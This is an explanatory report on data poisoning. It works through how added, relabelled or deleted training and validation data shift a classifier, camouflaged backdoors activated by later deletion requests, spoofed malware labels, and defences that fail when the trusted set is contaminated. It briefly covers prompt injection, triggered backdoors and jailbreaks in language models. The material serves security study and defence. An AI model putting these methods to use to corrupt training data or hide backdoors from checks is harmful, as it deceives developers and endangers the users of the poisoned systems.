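# Data poisoning: targeted and untargeted attacks on training data, and how poisoned data get in

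## Training data and the ways to attack a learning system

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data used to train or check a machine-learning system, so that the finished system serves the attacker. Developers build such a system by collecting examples and fitting a mathematical function to them, rather than by writing rules by hand. Anyone who can alter the examples therefore has some influence over the function.

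The study of data poisoning began in computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. The attack misled a program that generated signatures, the patterns a network uses to recognise computer worms (self-spreading programs). An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

### How a program learns to sort files

To build a program that sorts computer files into malicious and harmless, a developer first needs files already known to be one or the other. Collecting and labelling these files is slow and expensive. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that developers of security products may download the labels from outside vendors such as VirusTotal, an online service that checks submitted files for malware. The developer then turns each file into a list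 of measurements, called features, such as its size or how much of its code looks scrambled. A classifier is a function that takes the features and returns a class.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the task of finding that function as a minimisation:

f* = argmin over f in F of Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ denotes the features of the i-th file and yᵢ its label. F is the family of functions the developer allows, such as all straight lines or all neural networks of a certain shape. The loss ℓ measures how far the function's output is from the label, and a common choice is the squared error, (f(x) − y)². Training means finding the function in F with the smallest total loss over all the examples. For a neural network, training starts from random parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the function) and changes them in many small steps, each of which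 should reduce the total loss.

In an invented example with a single feature, a developer gives the label 0 to three harmless files with feature values of 1, 2 and 3, and the label 1 to three malicious files with values of 7, 8 and 9. The straight line with the smallest total squared error passes through 0.5 at a feature value of 5, so the program flags every file above 5 and lets the rest through. That value is the decision boundary, which separates inputs that receive one answer from inputs that receive the other. With two features the boundary would be a line, and in a neural network with thousands of features it is a surface that can bend in complicated ways.

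Now suppose an attacker adds two more files to the collection, both with a value of 7 and both labeled "harmless". With the old line, these two files contribute 1.31 to the total squared error, while the six original files together contribute 0.10. The fitting procedure reduces the total by making the line flatter and lower, which moves the boundary from 5 to about 6.6. A malicious file with a value of 6, which the program used to catch, now passes. The program still classifies all six original files correctly.

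The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Here it is two files out of eight, or 25 per cent, which would be very high in practice, but the mechanism does not depend on the scale. The attacker never touches the program. The ordinary fitting procedure, working as designed, produces the altered boundary.

### Training, validation and test sets

A function can have a small loss on its training examples and still do badly on new ones. Barreno and colleagues give the extreme case of a lookup table, which stores the right answer for every training example and is useless on anything new. A function that follows its training examples too closely overfits, and developers guard against this by dividing their data.

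The procedure fits the function to the examples in the training set. The developer uses the validation set to choose settings and to decide when to stop training. One such setting is the weight λ in a common variant of the formula above, which adds a penalty λJ(f) for complicated functions. A larger λ gives a simpler function that follows the data less closely, and the developer can try several values and keep the one that does best on the validation set. The developer sets the test set aside until the end, then uses it to measure how well the finished model performs. Usage varies, however. Cinà and colleagues use "validation phase" for a customer's check of a purchased model on data that the supplier has never seen, which is a test in the vocabulary above.

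All of this assumes that future data will follow the same distribution as the training data, which Barreno and colleagues call stationarity. An attacker can break this assumption through either the training data or the files the model later receives. The test set may not reveal the damage. In the invented example, the poisoned program would score perfectly on untampered test files with values between 1 and 3 and between 7 and 9, because none falls between 5 and 6.6, where the attacker's file will be.

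### What counts as data poisoning

In their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2e2025), Vassilev and colleagues define a data poisoning attack as one in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by "inserting or modifying training samples". They say such attacks apply to every way of training a model. That includes the training of the large language models behind chatbots, which learn mainly by predicting the next fragment of text and need no human labels for it.

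Other definitions differ in scope. *What Is Data Poisoning?* (Lyons-Cunha, 2024) counts deleting data as well as modifying or inserting it. *Data Poisoning*, an online reference page, includes the data developers use to validate or test a model. *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, from the UK AI Security Institute, focuses on language models and describes people who distribute online content designed to corrupt training data. That description leaves out other routes of entry, such as an employee with access to the stored files.

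The rest of this report uses the wider definition of data poisoning because it is more useful. Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or deleting data used to train or check a model, so that the resulting model serves the attacker. The definition includes deletion because removing data also changes the fitted model. If the attacker in the invented example only removed the malicious file with the value 7, the boundary would move from 5 to about 5.3. The definition includes validation data because developers use them to select the model. An attacker who corrupts them can lead the developer to choose a bad setting or stop training at the wrong time, without altering any training examples.

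The word "deliberately" is also important because training data can be flawed by accident. Analysts mislabel files, antivirus engines make mistakes, and a collection with few files from small software firms may produce a program that raises false alarms over those firms' products. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy excludes inaccuracy and other failures that arise without an adversary. Fitting works the same way whatever the motive, so if an analyst had mislabelled those two files with the value 7 by accident, the boundary would have moved just as far.

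Unlike accidental errors, poisoned examples are chosen for their effect. An attacker looks for examples that nobody will notice and can change tactics when a defence appears. Accidental errors have no such aim, and they shift the decision boundary in different directions. A defence that copes well with random labelling errors may therefore still fail against poisoning. It is also seldom possible to tell from a single wrong label whether it was malicious or accidental.

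### Evasion, prompt injection and model poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to fool a model that has already finished training. The owner of the malicious file with the value 6 could use evasion, rewriting the file until its value drops below 5, or use poisoning to move the boundary above 6. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, similarly distinguishes evasion, which leaves the model intact, from poisoning, which acts during training and can therefore have lasting effects on the model's behaviour.

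Evasion can be simple. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords). Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images. One kind of poisoning, the backdoor attack, also involves changing an input, as evasion does. The attacker influences the training data so that the model learns a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a certain trigger, and must later place that trigger in an input to use the backdoor.

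Prompt injection targets language models in use. An application's developer gives the model instructions, and the model then receives text from users, documents or web pages through the same channel. Nothing reliably separates the instructions from the other text, so hostile instructions hidden in that text can override the developer's. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes commands typed into a form. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. In the indirect version, a third party plants the instructions in a source that the model will read, and the user is often the victim.

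Neither version changes the model's parameters, so once the hostile text is gone from the input, its influence normally goes with it. The type of attack therefore depends more on when the model reads a page than on the page's content. A web page with hidden instructions carries a prompt injection if a model reads it while answering a question, and it may become poison if a developer collects it for the next round of training.

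In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly instead of tampering with the training data. Vassilev and colleagues find it most often in federated learning, where many participants train on their own machines and send only their updates to a central server, and in supply chains, where a developer builds on someone else's model. For the file-sorting program, this could mean that the supplier of a ready-made detector has tampered with it, and the customer could inspect every training file without finding the tampering.

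Some surveys combine these categories. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) also uses "data poisoning" for cases in which the attacker gains some control over the learning process, such as when a customer outsources all of the training to an untrustworthy firm. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) groups data poisoning with harmful fine-tuning (further training on a small, carefully chosen dataset that weakens a model's safeguards) and jailbreaks (prompts that bypass those safeguards). This grouping has some logic, since all three use data to act on a model. But narrower categories are more helpful to a defender, because cleaning the training set may stop data poisoning but does nothing against a supplier who edits the model's parameters.

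### The attacker's goal, means and knowledge

We can't judge how dangerous an attack is without knowing what the attacker wants, knows and can alter. Published results often differ more on these points than in how clever their methods are.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the kind of harm. An availability attack makes the system unusable; the file-sorting program might raise so many false alarms that the staff switch it off. An integrity attack makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, for instance by letting one piece of malware through. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model. Barreno and colleagues add a separate, continuous scale for how specific the aim is, from targeted attacks on chosen cases to untargeted attacks on general performance. Cinà and colleagues also distinguish attackers who need one particular wrong answer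 from those who will accept any. This distinction matters for a program that assigns malware to dozens of families, but not for one with two classes, where only one wrong answer is possible.

Attackers can usually do less than the invented example suggests. Malware writers can submit files to the services from which developers collect training data, but they do not normally choose the labels, which come from antivirus signatures or other outside methods. Vassilev and colleagues call this restriction a label limit, and an attack that works under it a clean-label attack. Under this limit, the two files with the value 7 would have to be files that the antivirus engines had labeled harmless.

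Researchers also have to specify how much the attacker can change each training example. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes one version in which the attacker can shift training points only within set bounds, and another in which the attacker can replace them with almost anything. A defence that works in the first version may not work in the second.

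How the victim uses the data also matters. The developer may train a model from scratch or fine-tune an existing one, which means training it a little further on a smaller dataset. Some systems keep learning from new data. For example, a malware detector's developer continually adds recent files to keep up with new malware, and each update gives an attacker another chance to poison the data. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that gradual attacks on such systems may be hard to detect.

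A white-box attacker knows the training data and the model's design and settings. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* also assumes the attacker knows the parameter values at every step of training. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study this case because it is the worst one, and a defence that withstands it does not depend on the attacker's ignorance. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send it inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls between the two and may, for example, know the model's design but not its parameters, or have data of the same kind as the training set.

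The labels "grey-box" and "black-box" are not used consistently. Attackers with partial knowledge commonly collect similar data, train a substitute model on them, work out the poison against the substitute and then use it on the real target. Vassilev and colleagues discuss this method under grey-box attacks. Cinà and colleagues class it as black-box, while noting that it presupposes partial knowledge of the training data or the target model. An attack described as "black-box" may therefore require much more knowledge than the name implies.

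*Wild Patterns Reloaded* also considers whether the attacker knows in advance exactly which inputs the model should get wrong, which earlier work had mostly left unstated. Some attacks depend on this knowledge, because poison prepared for one file may have no effect on a slightly different file, even one from the same malware family.

Secrecy is a weak defence against these attacks. Barreno and colleagues follow standard security practice in assuming that the adversary knows the learning algorithm, and they doubt that a developer gains much by hiding the training set. Their doubt seems reasonable for a malware detector, since some of the files in its training set came from attackers.

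## Adding, changing and deleting training or validation data

An attacker with access to a dataset can add, change or delete examples. A simple detector makes the effects easy to compare. Suppose it gives every file a score and flags any file above a threshold, set halfway between the mean scores of the harmless and malicious training files. If the harmless files score 1, 2, 2 and 3 (a mean of 2) and the malicious files score 7, 8, 8 and 9 (a mean of 8), the threshold is 5. The attacker has another malicious file that scores 5.1, so the detector just catches it.

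| Operation on one training file | Harmless mean | Malicious mean | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Add a file scoring 10, labelled harmless | 3.6 | 8 | 5.8 |
| Relabel the 7 as harmless | 3 | 8.33 | 5.67 |
| Delete the 7 | 2 | 8.33 | 5.17 |

Any one of these operations lets the attacker's file through. Deletion moves the threshold least, because an attacker can only remove existing files, and here they all score near the mean of their class. Removing a file with score x from a class of n files with mean m shifts the mean by (m − x)/(n − 1), and the threshold by half of that. Removing the malicious file that scores 7 raises the malicious mean by 1/3 and the threshold by 1/6. Relabelling that file as harmless raises the malicious mean by the same amount and also raises the harmless mean, since 7 is far above the harmless mean of 2. An added file can have as extreme a score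 as the scoring allows, and one labelled harmless with a score of 20 would raise the threshold to 6.8.

Deleting a file can move the threshold more than adding one when a class is small. Suppose the collection held 400 harmless files with a mean score of 2 and only two malicious files, scoring 7 and 9. The threshold would again be 5. Adding the file with the score of 10 to the harmless class would move it to 5.01, while deleting the 7 would move it to 5.5. Rare groups in a real training set are vulnerable to deletion in the same way. If a malware family has three known samples and someone deletes all three, the model has no example of that family to learn from, and the size of the dataset hardly changes.

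### Adding examples, and how to count them

Adding data takes the least access. The attacker needs only to contribute to a source the developer collects from, as malware writers do when they upload files to a scanning service. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Poison* that researchers commonly limit the attacker to adding a small number of points, much like someone who contributes to a large public dataset. Di and colleagues call the power to modify or delete existing points "less easily motivated". Getting the added data labelled as the attacker wants is harder than adding it. The attacker must get the file in the table labelled harmless, even though its score of 10 is higher than that of any known malware in the collection.

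The added file is one of nine training files, a poisoning rate of 11 per cent. If the collection were a thousand times larger, with 4,000 files in each class and the same means, one such file would move the threshold from 5 to 5.001, and the attacker would need 1,000 of them to reach 5.8 again. For a rule that works with averages, the outcome therefore depends on the poisoning rate rather than on the number of poisoned files alone.

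That need not hold for a model flexible enough to learn rare patterns. If a few hundred poisoned examples share a feature that no clean example has, additional clean data do not contradict what the model learns from them, and the number of poisoned examples may matter more than the rate. The number also better reflects the attacker's effort, since every file takes work to make and submit. Comparing rates can therefore exaggerate the difference in effort between experiments on datasets of different sizes. Di and colleagues poisoned 0.6 per cent of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and 6.3 per cent of Imagenette, which has about 900 larger photographs in each of ten classes. The rate for Imagenette was ten times higher, but it amounted to roughly 570 images, compared with 300 for CIFAR-10.

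The poisoning rate does not account for deletion. Once the attacker has deleted the 7 files, every remaining file is genuine and correctly labelled, so the poisoning rate of the final training set is zero. Measuring the deletion requires counting the missing files as a share of the original collection, and the developer may have no record of what it contained.

### Changing labels

To change existing examples, an attacker needs more: write access to the stored data, control of a source before the developer copies it, or influence over whoever supplies the labels. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) divides attacks by whether the attacker alters the labels, the features or both. In label flipping, the attacker gives training examples wrong labels and leaves their features unchanged. A corrupt employee at the firm that supplies the malware detector's labels could do this without modifying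 a file.

The effect of flipping a label depends on which one the attacker chooses. In the invented example, relabelling the 7 as harmless raises the threshold to 5.67, while relabelling the 9 raises it to only 5.53. Relabelling a harmless file as malicious lowers the threshold, so flipping one of the eight labels at random is as likely to make the detector stricter as more lenient.

Random label flips can still do harm when there are many of them. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) gave randomly chosen wrong labels to 5, 10 or 20 per cent of 8,000 training images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested three kinds of classifier on 2,000 untouched images. With 20 per cent of the labels wrong, accuracy fell from 90.05 to 83.00 per cent for logistic regression and from 84.00 to 79.05 per cent for a linear support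 vector machine (SVM), both of which separate classes with straight boundaries. The accuracy of a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, fell only from 94.75 to 94.00 per cent, probably because each wrong label misleads only a few trees and the rest outvote them.

On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing instead of digits, the pattern was similar, but the linear SVM lost slightly more accuracy at 10 per cent (6.60 points) than at 20 per cent (6.00 points). Khan and Abusaqer used a single fixed random seed, so differences of that size may be due to chance. Their attacker also blindly chose which labels to flip, so the forest's good results are little evidence of how it would perform against someone who picks the most damaging flips.

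### Changing features: clean-label attacks

An attacker who doesn't control the labels can still fool the invented detector with a crude attack. If the attacker submits a new malicious file with a score of 10 and the antivirus engines correctly label it malicious, the malicious mean rises from 8 to 8.4 and the threshold from 5 to 5.2. The file with the score of 5.1 then falls below the threshold and passes, even though every label in the training set is correct.

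To poison photographs, attackers usually make slight changes to the pixels of correctly labelled images. Di and colleagues allowed each pixel's brightness to change by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, so that a person would still give the altered image its old label. Such small changes can still greatly alter the image's effect on the network. Feature-collision attacks, for instance, alter a training image until the network represents it much like the picture the attacker wants misclassified. Di and colleagues admit that "clean label" is not a precise notion, since it depends on whether a human inspector would find the example suspicious.

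Zeng and colleagues tested whether people could spot poisoned images by inspecting them. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, poisoned 10 per cent of each set, using a different published attack for each, and recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies. Three people checked each set, and nobody checked more than one. The inspectors saw each image with its label and decided whether it was clean.

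Inspectors caught 91.67 per cent of the examples in which only the label was wrong. They missed 10.8 per cent on average when the attack altered both the label and the features, and more than 86 per cent when it altered only the features. The latter is close to the miss rate of about 90 per cent that Zeng and colleagues give for random guessing. The inspectors also rejected 9.13 per cent of the clean images.

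These figures are hard to reconcile with eCampusOntario's textbook page *Attack Method and Examples*, which says that data with flipped labels appear clean on inspection. The image alone does look clean, but an inspector can easily see that a picture of a frog doesn't match the label "airplane", and Zeng and colleagues' results support this. Flipped labels may well be harder to spot in malware data than in photographs, because a mismatch is less obvious when the label is attached to a row of measurements taken from a computer file.

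### Deletion requests as an attack

Deleting examples from a stored dataset normally takes write access, as changing them does, but data-protection law has opened another way. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act require organisations to delete a person's data on request. Di and colleagues cite official guidance and a 2021 case at the US Federal Trade Commission as signs that this duty may extend to models trained on the data. Machine unlearning is meant to meet the duty by making a trained model behave as if it had never seen the deleted examples. The surest method is to retrain from scratch without them, but that is slow and expensive, so much research is on approximate shortcuts.

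An outsider can thus delete training examples, though only those they contributed. This would be harmless if the examples were ordinary, but an attacker can plant examples in order to delete them later. For example, the attacker could add two files to the original eight: one with a score of 10 labelled harmless, and one with a score of 0 labelled malicious. The first file alone would raise the threshold to 5.8, but with both files the harmless mean is 3.6, the malicious mean is 6.4, and the threshold stays at 5. The developer tests the detector and finds nothing wrong. Months later the attacker asks for the file with the score of 0 to be removed, and the threshold rises by 0.8 to 5.8, compared with a change of 0.17 when an honest file was deleted.

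In what Di and colleagues call a camouflaged poisoning attack, the attacker contributes a poison set and a camouflage set, and the victim trains on both along with the clean data. The trained model gives the right answer on a target image chosen by the attacker. After a request to delete the camouflage, the victim retrains on the clean data and the poison, and the new model gives the wrong answer on that image. The attacker knows the design of the victim's model and can use a trained copy to compute gradients, which give the direction in which each training example pushes the parameters.

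In one special case the camouflage cancels the poison exactly. Suppose there are two classes, written y = 1 and y = −1, and the training loss on an example is −y·f(x), where f(x) is the model's output. For each poisoned example (x, y) the attacker adds the same image with the opposite label, (x, −y). The two losses add up to

−y·f(x) + y·f(x) = 0

whatever the parameters are, so training proceeds as though neither example existed. The trick works only with two classes and this kind of loss, and a developer can defeat it by removing every image that appears with both labels. Di and colleagues therefore also made clean-label camouflage. They adjusted the pixels of correctly labelled images until the training steps these images cause point in the direction that restores the right answer on the target.

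They tested both versions on a linear SVM that classifies CIFAR-10 images as animals or machines. For convenience, they altered existing training images instead of adding new ones. The poison was 100 images, or 0.2 per cent of the training set, and the camouflage was 100 or 200 images. The table gives results for ten runs per setting. The camouflage rate is calculated only from runs in which the poison had worked, so the last column multiplies the other two rates.

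| Camouflage | Largest pixel change | Poison works | Camouflage hides it | Whole attack works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite labels, 100 images | 8 | 70% | 71.5% | 50% |
| Opposite labels, 100 images | 16 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Clean-label, 200 images | 8 | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Clean-label, 200 images | 16 | 100% | 70% | 70% |

Stronger poison is harder to hide, as the camouflage column shows. The SVM's validation accuracy stayed between 81.6 and 81.8 per cent throughout, so a routine accuracy check would have missed the attack both before and after the deletion. With neural networks on the full ten-class task, camouflage succeeded at least 70 per cent of the time for four network designs and about 30 per cent for two others. On Imagenette with a ResNet-18 network, the poison worked in 40 per cent of runs and the camouflage in half of those, or 20 per cent overall. There the poison and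 camouflage together made up about 13 per cent of the training set, and validation accuracy changed by up to 7 per cent, enough for an attentive developer to notice.

Di and colleagues argue that even a 20 per cent success rate is a credible threat, because an attacker can rehearse the attack privately and ten attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to about 90 per cent. That figure is correct if the attempts are independent. In their experiments, however, each new random seed also selected a new target image, and some targets are presumably easier than others. An attacker targeting one particular image may therefore gain much less from trying again.

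The attacker does gain control over timing. Ordinary poison takes effect when the developer deploys the model, whereas camouflaged poison takes effect only after a deletion request. Di and colleagues imagine someone who uses this to make a platform's filter pass an indecent image of a politician shortly before an election. The delay also helps the attacker evade checks made before release. *ReVeil* (2025), which hides a backdoor in the same way, assumes that the provider looks for signs of poisoning after training and that the backdoor becomes usable only later, through deletion requests. The attacker can prepare the data without access to the provider's model. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a related method called BAMU, in which successive requests gradually activate the backdoor.

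Some attacks on unlearning have other aims. Di and colleagues took their idea from work by Marchant and others, who added noise to training data so that deletion requests would force the victim into compute-intensive full retraining far more often than usual. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* also lists over-unlearning, in which malicious requests reduce the model's general accuracy. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) uses benign but informative examples, and none of the passive poison detectors it tried on CIFAR-10 could detect them. This is unsurprising, because these detectors look for the traces that poisoned examples leave inside a network. A provider would do better to check how each batch of deletions changes the model's predictions, though a change on a single unknown target would be easy to miss.

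### What depends on the validation data

Validation data affect the finished system even though no parameters are fitted to them. Corrupted validation data can end training too early or let it run until the model overfits. If a developer replaces a detector only when the new version does better on the validation set, an attacker who corrupts that set can block an update that would have caught the attacker's files. A customer who outsources training may have no protection other than checking the model on separate data.

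Alarm thresholds are perhaps the easiest of these to attack. Suppose a developer trains a scoring function and then chooses the lowest threshold that gives at most one false alarm on the harmless validation files. If two malicious files that score 6 are mislabelled as harmless in the validation data, the threshold rises to at least 6, even though the scoring function and the training data are unchanged.

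Developers also use the validation set to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the penalty weight λ. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, show how much can hang on them. Earlier studies of poisoning had assumed that the developer picks λ once and never revises it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let the developer choose λ on a small trusted validation set while the attacker, who knows the whole system and that set too, designs the poison to do as much damage as possible:

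min over λ, max over P of L(V, w*), where w* = argmin over w of L(T ∪ P, λ, w)

T is the set of remaining clean training examples, P is the set of poisoned ones, and V is the trusted validation set. L is the loss and w is the model's parameters. The inner problem is ordinary training on the mixed data. In the outer problem, the developer tries to lower the validation loss and the attacker tries to raise it.

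The experiments used three tasks with two classes each: the digits 0 and 8, trousers and pullovers, and airplanes and frogs. Each task had 5,000 training images, of which the attacker replaced up to 1,750 (35 per cent). The trusted validation set had 500 images, or 1,000 for the airplanes and frogs. All results are averages over ten random splits of the data. With logistic regression, test error rose sharply under attack when the model had no penalty, or when the developer had chosen the penalty's strength, λ, on clean data and kept it fixed. A very large fixed λ limited the damage but reduced accuracy when there was no attack. When the developer learned λ from the trusted set, the error grew only moderately under attack, and without an attack the model did about as well as one with no penalty. The learned λ rose with the amount of poison and then levelled off.

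A few hundred clean images and a standard technique thus gave a lot of protection. But Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume that those images are clean, and the protection depends entirely on that assumption. They point out that cross-validation, which takes its validation examples from the training data in rotation, would put poison in both the training and validation parts of every split and lose the benefit. An attacker with access to the validation set could also add examples that resemble the poison, so that a small λ, which lets the model fit the poison closely, would appear to be better.

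A larger trusted validation set does not always help. When the developer learned λ, test error was lower with a smaller set for the digits and clothing, but with a larger set for the airplanes and frogs. In this worst case the attacker also knows the validation set, and more validation data let him design poison that works better on new images.

### Defences that need a trusted set

Many defences against poisoning assume that the developer has a small set of clean examples. They use it to learn what clean data look like, to search a model for backdoors or to remove a backdoor by retraining. Zeng and colleagues tested five such defences with a clean set and with one that contained some poisoned examples.

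| Defence and its task | Poison in the trusted set | Measure | Clean set | Contaminated set | No defence or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector: find poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Poison found | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD: recognise models with a backdoor | 10 of 1,000 | Area under the ROC curve | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% |
| Neural Cleanse: remove a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | Backdoor still works | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
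| I-BAU: remove a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | Backdoor still works | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net: train despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Test accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen compromised model as more suspicious than a clean one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The Frequency Detector did worst, going from nearly perfect to far worse than guessing with one poisoned image among a hundred, presumably because it had learned to treat the attacker's trigger as a normal feature of clean images. I-BAU removes a backdoor by retraining the model on trusted images that carry a trigger together with their correct labels. It places the trigger on fewer images than Neural Cleanse does, and Zeng and colleagues think this is why eight poisoned examples were enough to make it ineffective.

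The paper's abstract says that performance collapses with less than 1 per cent of poison in the trusted set, but strictly that is true only of I-BAU. The trusted set was exactly 1 per cent poisoned for the Frequency Detector and MNTD, and 3 per cent for Neural Cleanse. MW-Net still did better than no defence with a fifth of its trusted labels wrong. How clean the trusted set must be therefore depends on the defence, and some defences need it to be almost perfectly clean.

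A developer whose data all come from untrusted sources cannot easily reach that standard. The human inspectors missed about a tenth of the poison even in the attacks they were good at spotting. Automatic selection was erratic. Against one clean-label backdoor attack, a method that ranked images by their distance from a typical member of their class chose 100 images for the attacked class, all of them poisoned. Random selection would have given 90 clean ones. Zeng and colleagues report that their own filter, META-SIFT, made perfectly clean selections under a wide range of attacks, though it depends on poison differing statistically from clean data.

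### Corrupting a test set

Whether tampering with a test set counts as data poisoning depends on the definition. Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning in the training stage. They list control over test data among an attacker's capabilities, but by this they mean altering inputs to a deployed model. On that view, editing a held-out test set is not poisoning, because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

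Whether tampering with test data counts as poisoning seems to depend on what the developer does with the test result. Suppose poison has already raised the invented detector's threshold to 5.8, and the test set contains a malicious file with a score of 5.5 that would expose the problem. An accomplice deletes that file or relabels it as harmless. The detector now passes with a perfect score, and the developer releases it in place of the older one with the threshold of 5. The tampering changed neither detector's parameters, but it led customers to run the detector the attacker wanted, so it meets the wider definition of poisoning. If the developer had already released the detector and wanted the score only for a brochure, the same tampering would be fraud about the model but would not affect the model itself.

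## Targeted and untargeted attacks on a malware detector

An attacker who can add, relabel or delete a malware detector's training files may want to raise its errors in general, which is called an untargeted attack. For example, a rival who wants customers to abandon the product would try to cause errors on as many files as possible. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to change the output on chosen files while the rest stays normal. A malware writer may need the detector to be wrong about only one file, and would like it to work well otherwise so that customers keep trusting it.

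### The attacker's objective

Both kinds of attack fit the same two-level problem:

max over P of A(w*), where w* = argmin over w of L(T ∪ P, w)

As before, T is the clean training data, P the poison, w the model's parameters and L the training loss. The inner problem is ordinary training on the mixed data. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poison that makes the trained model score highest on the attacker's own measure, A. The attacker can't set the parameters directly, so they have to predict which parameters training will produce for each possible P. For large neural networks, this takes a great deal of computation.

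In an untargeted attack, A is the average loss over everything the detector will meet in use:

A(w*) = E[ℓ(f(x; w*), y)], with (x, y) drawn from the whole data distribution

In a targeted attack, A covers only a set C of chosen cases, and there is a condition on the rest:

A(w*) = average of ℓ(f(x; w*), y) over C, while the average loss outside C rises by at most ε

Without the condition, the attacker could succeed by wrecking the whole detector, since a detector that flags every file also flags the chosen one. Cinà and colleagues write the targeted problem slightly differently. Their attacker minimises the sum of two losses, one on ordinary files with their true labels and one on the chosen files. For this to work, the chosen files must carry the labels the attacker wants. Minimising a sum allows any drop in performance on ordinary files if the gain on the chosen files is large enough, whereas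 ε limits that drop.

The measure A does not have to count errors. Cinà and colleagues mention "sponge" poisoning, which makes a model slower to answer. Like an untargeted attack, it harms every user, though the answers may all be correct.

### What 10,000 test files reveal

Suppose a developer tests a malware detector on 10,000 files and it classifies 98 per cent of them correctly, making 200 errors. An untargeted attack cuts the accuracy to 85 per cent, which raises the number of errors to 1,500, and the developer will notice.

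A targeted attack lets one more malicious file through. If that file is in the test set, the number of errors rises from 200 to 201 and the accuracy falls to 97.99 per cent. It is more likely that the file isn't in the test set and neither figure changes, since the attacker may not have written the file yet when the developer collects the test set.

One extra error would not be noticeable in the total, even if it were counted. With a true error rate of 2 per cent, a random sample of 10,000 files would contain 200 errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. Any count between about 172 and 228 would therefore look normal.

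This difference also limits where an attacker can use each kind of attack. Cinà and colleagues conclude that a malicious firm hired to train a model could not feasibly reduce its general accuracy, because the model would then fail the customer's check.

### Spoofing the labels of Android apps

*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) covers both targeted and untargeted attacks on Android malware detectors. *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* has since accepted the paper for publication.

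Developers of malware detectors often take their labels from VirusTotal, which runs each submitted file through more than 70 commercial antivirus engines. They label an app as malicious if enough engines flag it. Many engines look for signatures, such as the digital fingerprint of a known malicious file. An attacker can place a tiny, well-known malicious file inside a harmless app, where it does nothing but causes the engines to flag the app. A developer who later downloads that app for training gets a harmless program labelled as malware.

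Lan and colleagues call this label spoofing. The result is much the same as label flipping, though the attacker never assigns a label or breaks into a database. The common programs that turn apps into features ignore the part that holds the hidden file, so the detector trains on the same features as the original app's, but with the wrong label.

Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal to test whether scanners would flag them. Every app triggered detections, from an average of 13 of 62 engines. As a control, the team repackaged 20,284 harmless apps without adding anything, and no engine flagged any of them. The hidden file, rather than the repackaging, therefore caused the detections.

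The developer's detection threshold determines whether the false label reaches a training set. A threshold of five detections would let in nearly all of these apps as malware, while a threshold of 20 would keep most of them out. Repackaging invalidates an app's digital signature. Lan and colleagues suggest that antivirus firms could use lists of original signatures to protect some legitimate apps.

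The team then asked VirusTotal to delete the 160 apps and simulated the poisoning of detectors on its own copy of the data, to avoid polluting data that others train on. The experiments show that scanners can produce false labels and that false labels damage detectors, but nobody carried out the full attack against a working product.

The data came from apps collected between September 2022 and April 2023. There were 20,329 malicious apps from 196 families and 20,769 harmless ones from 50 categories of the Google Play Store. Four fifths served for training and one fifth for testing, in ten random splits. The team used three published ways of extracting features:

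- Drebin records an app's permissions, its calls to system functions and the network addresses it contains.
- MaMaDroid records how often one kind of system call follows another.
- MalScan records which functions are most central in the network of calls within the app.

They trained three kinds of model with Drebin: a linear SVM, a neural network, and boosted trees (a series of decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it). They trained a random forest with each of the others.

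### Making the detector unusable

For the untargeted attack, Lan and colleagues labelled randomly chosen harmless training apps as malware. The table shows how much malware each detector caught with its alarm threshold set to allow false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless apps.

| Detector | No poison | 1% poison | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear SVM | 92.4% | 91.4% | 86.5% | 74.6% | 57.3% |
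| Drebin, boosted trees | 96.5% | 96.0% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Drebin, neural network | 90.3% | 88.3% | 77.7% | 56.6% | 46.7% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 85.8% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| MalScan, random forest | 88.4% | 88.5% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 81.6% |

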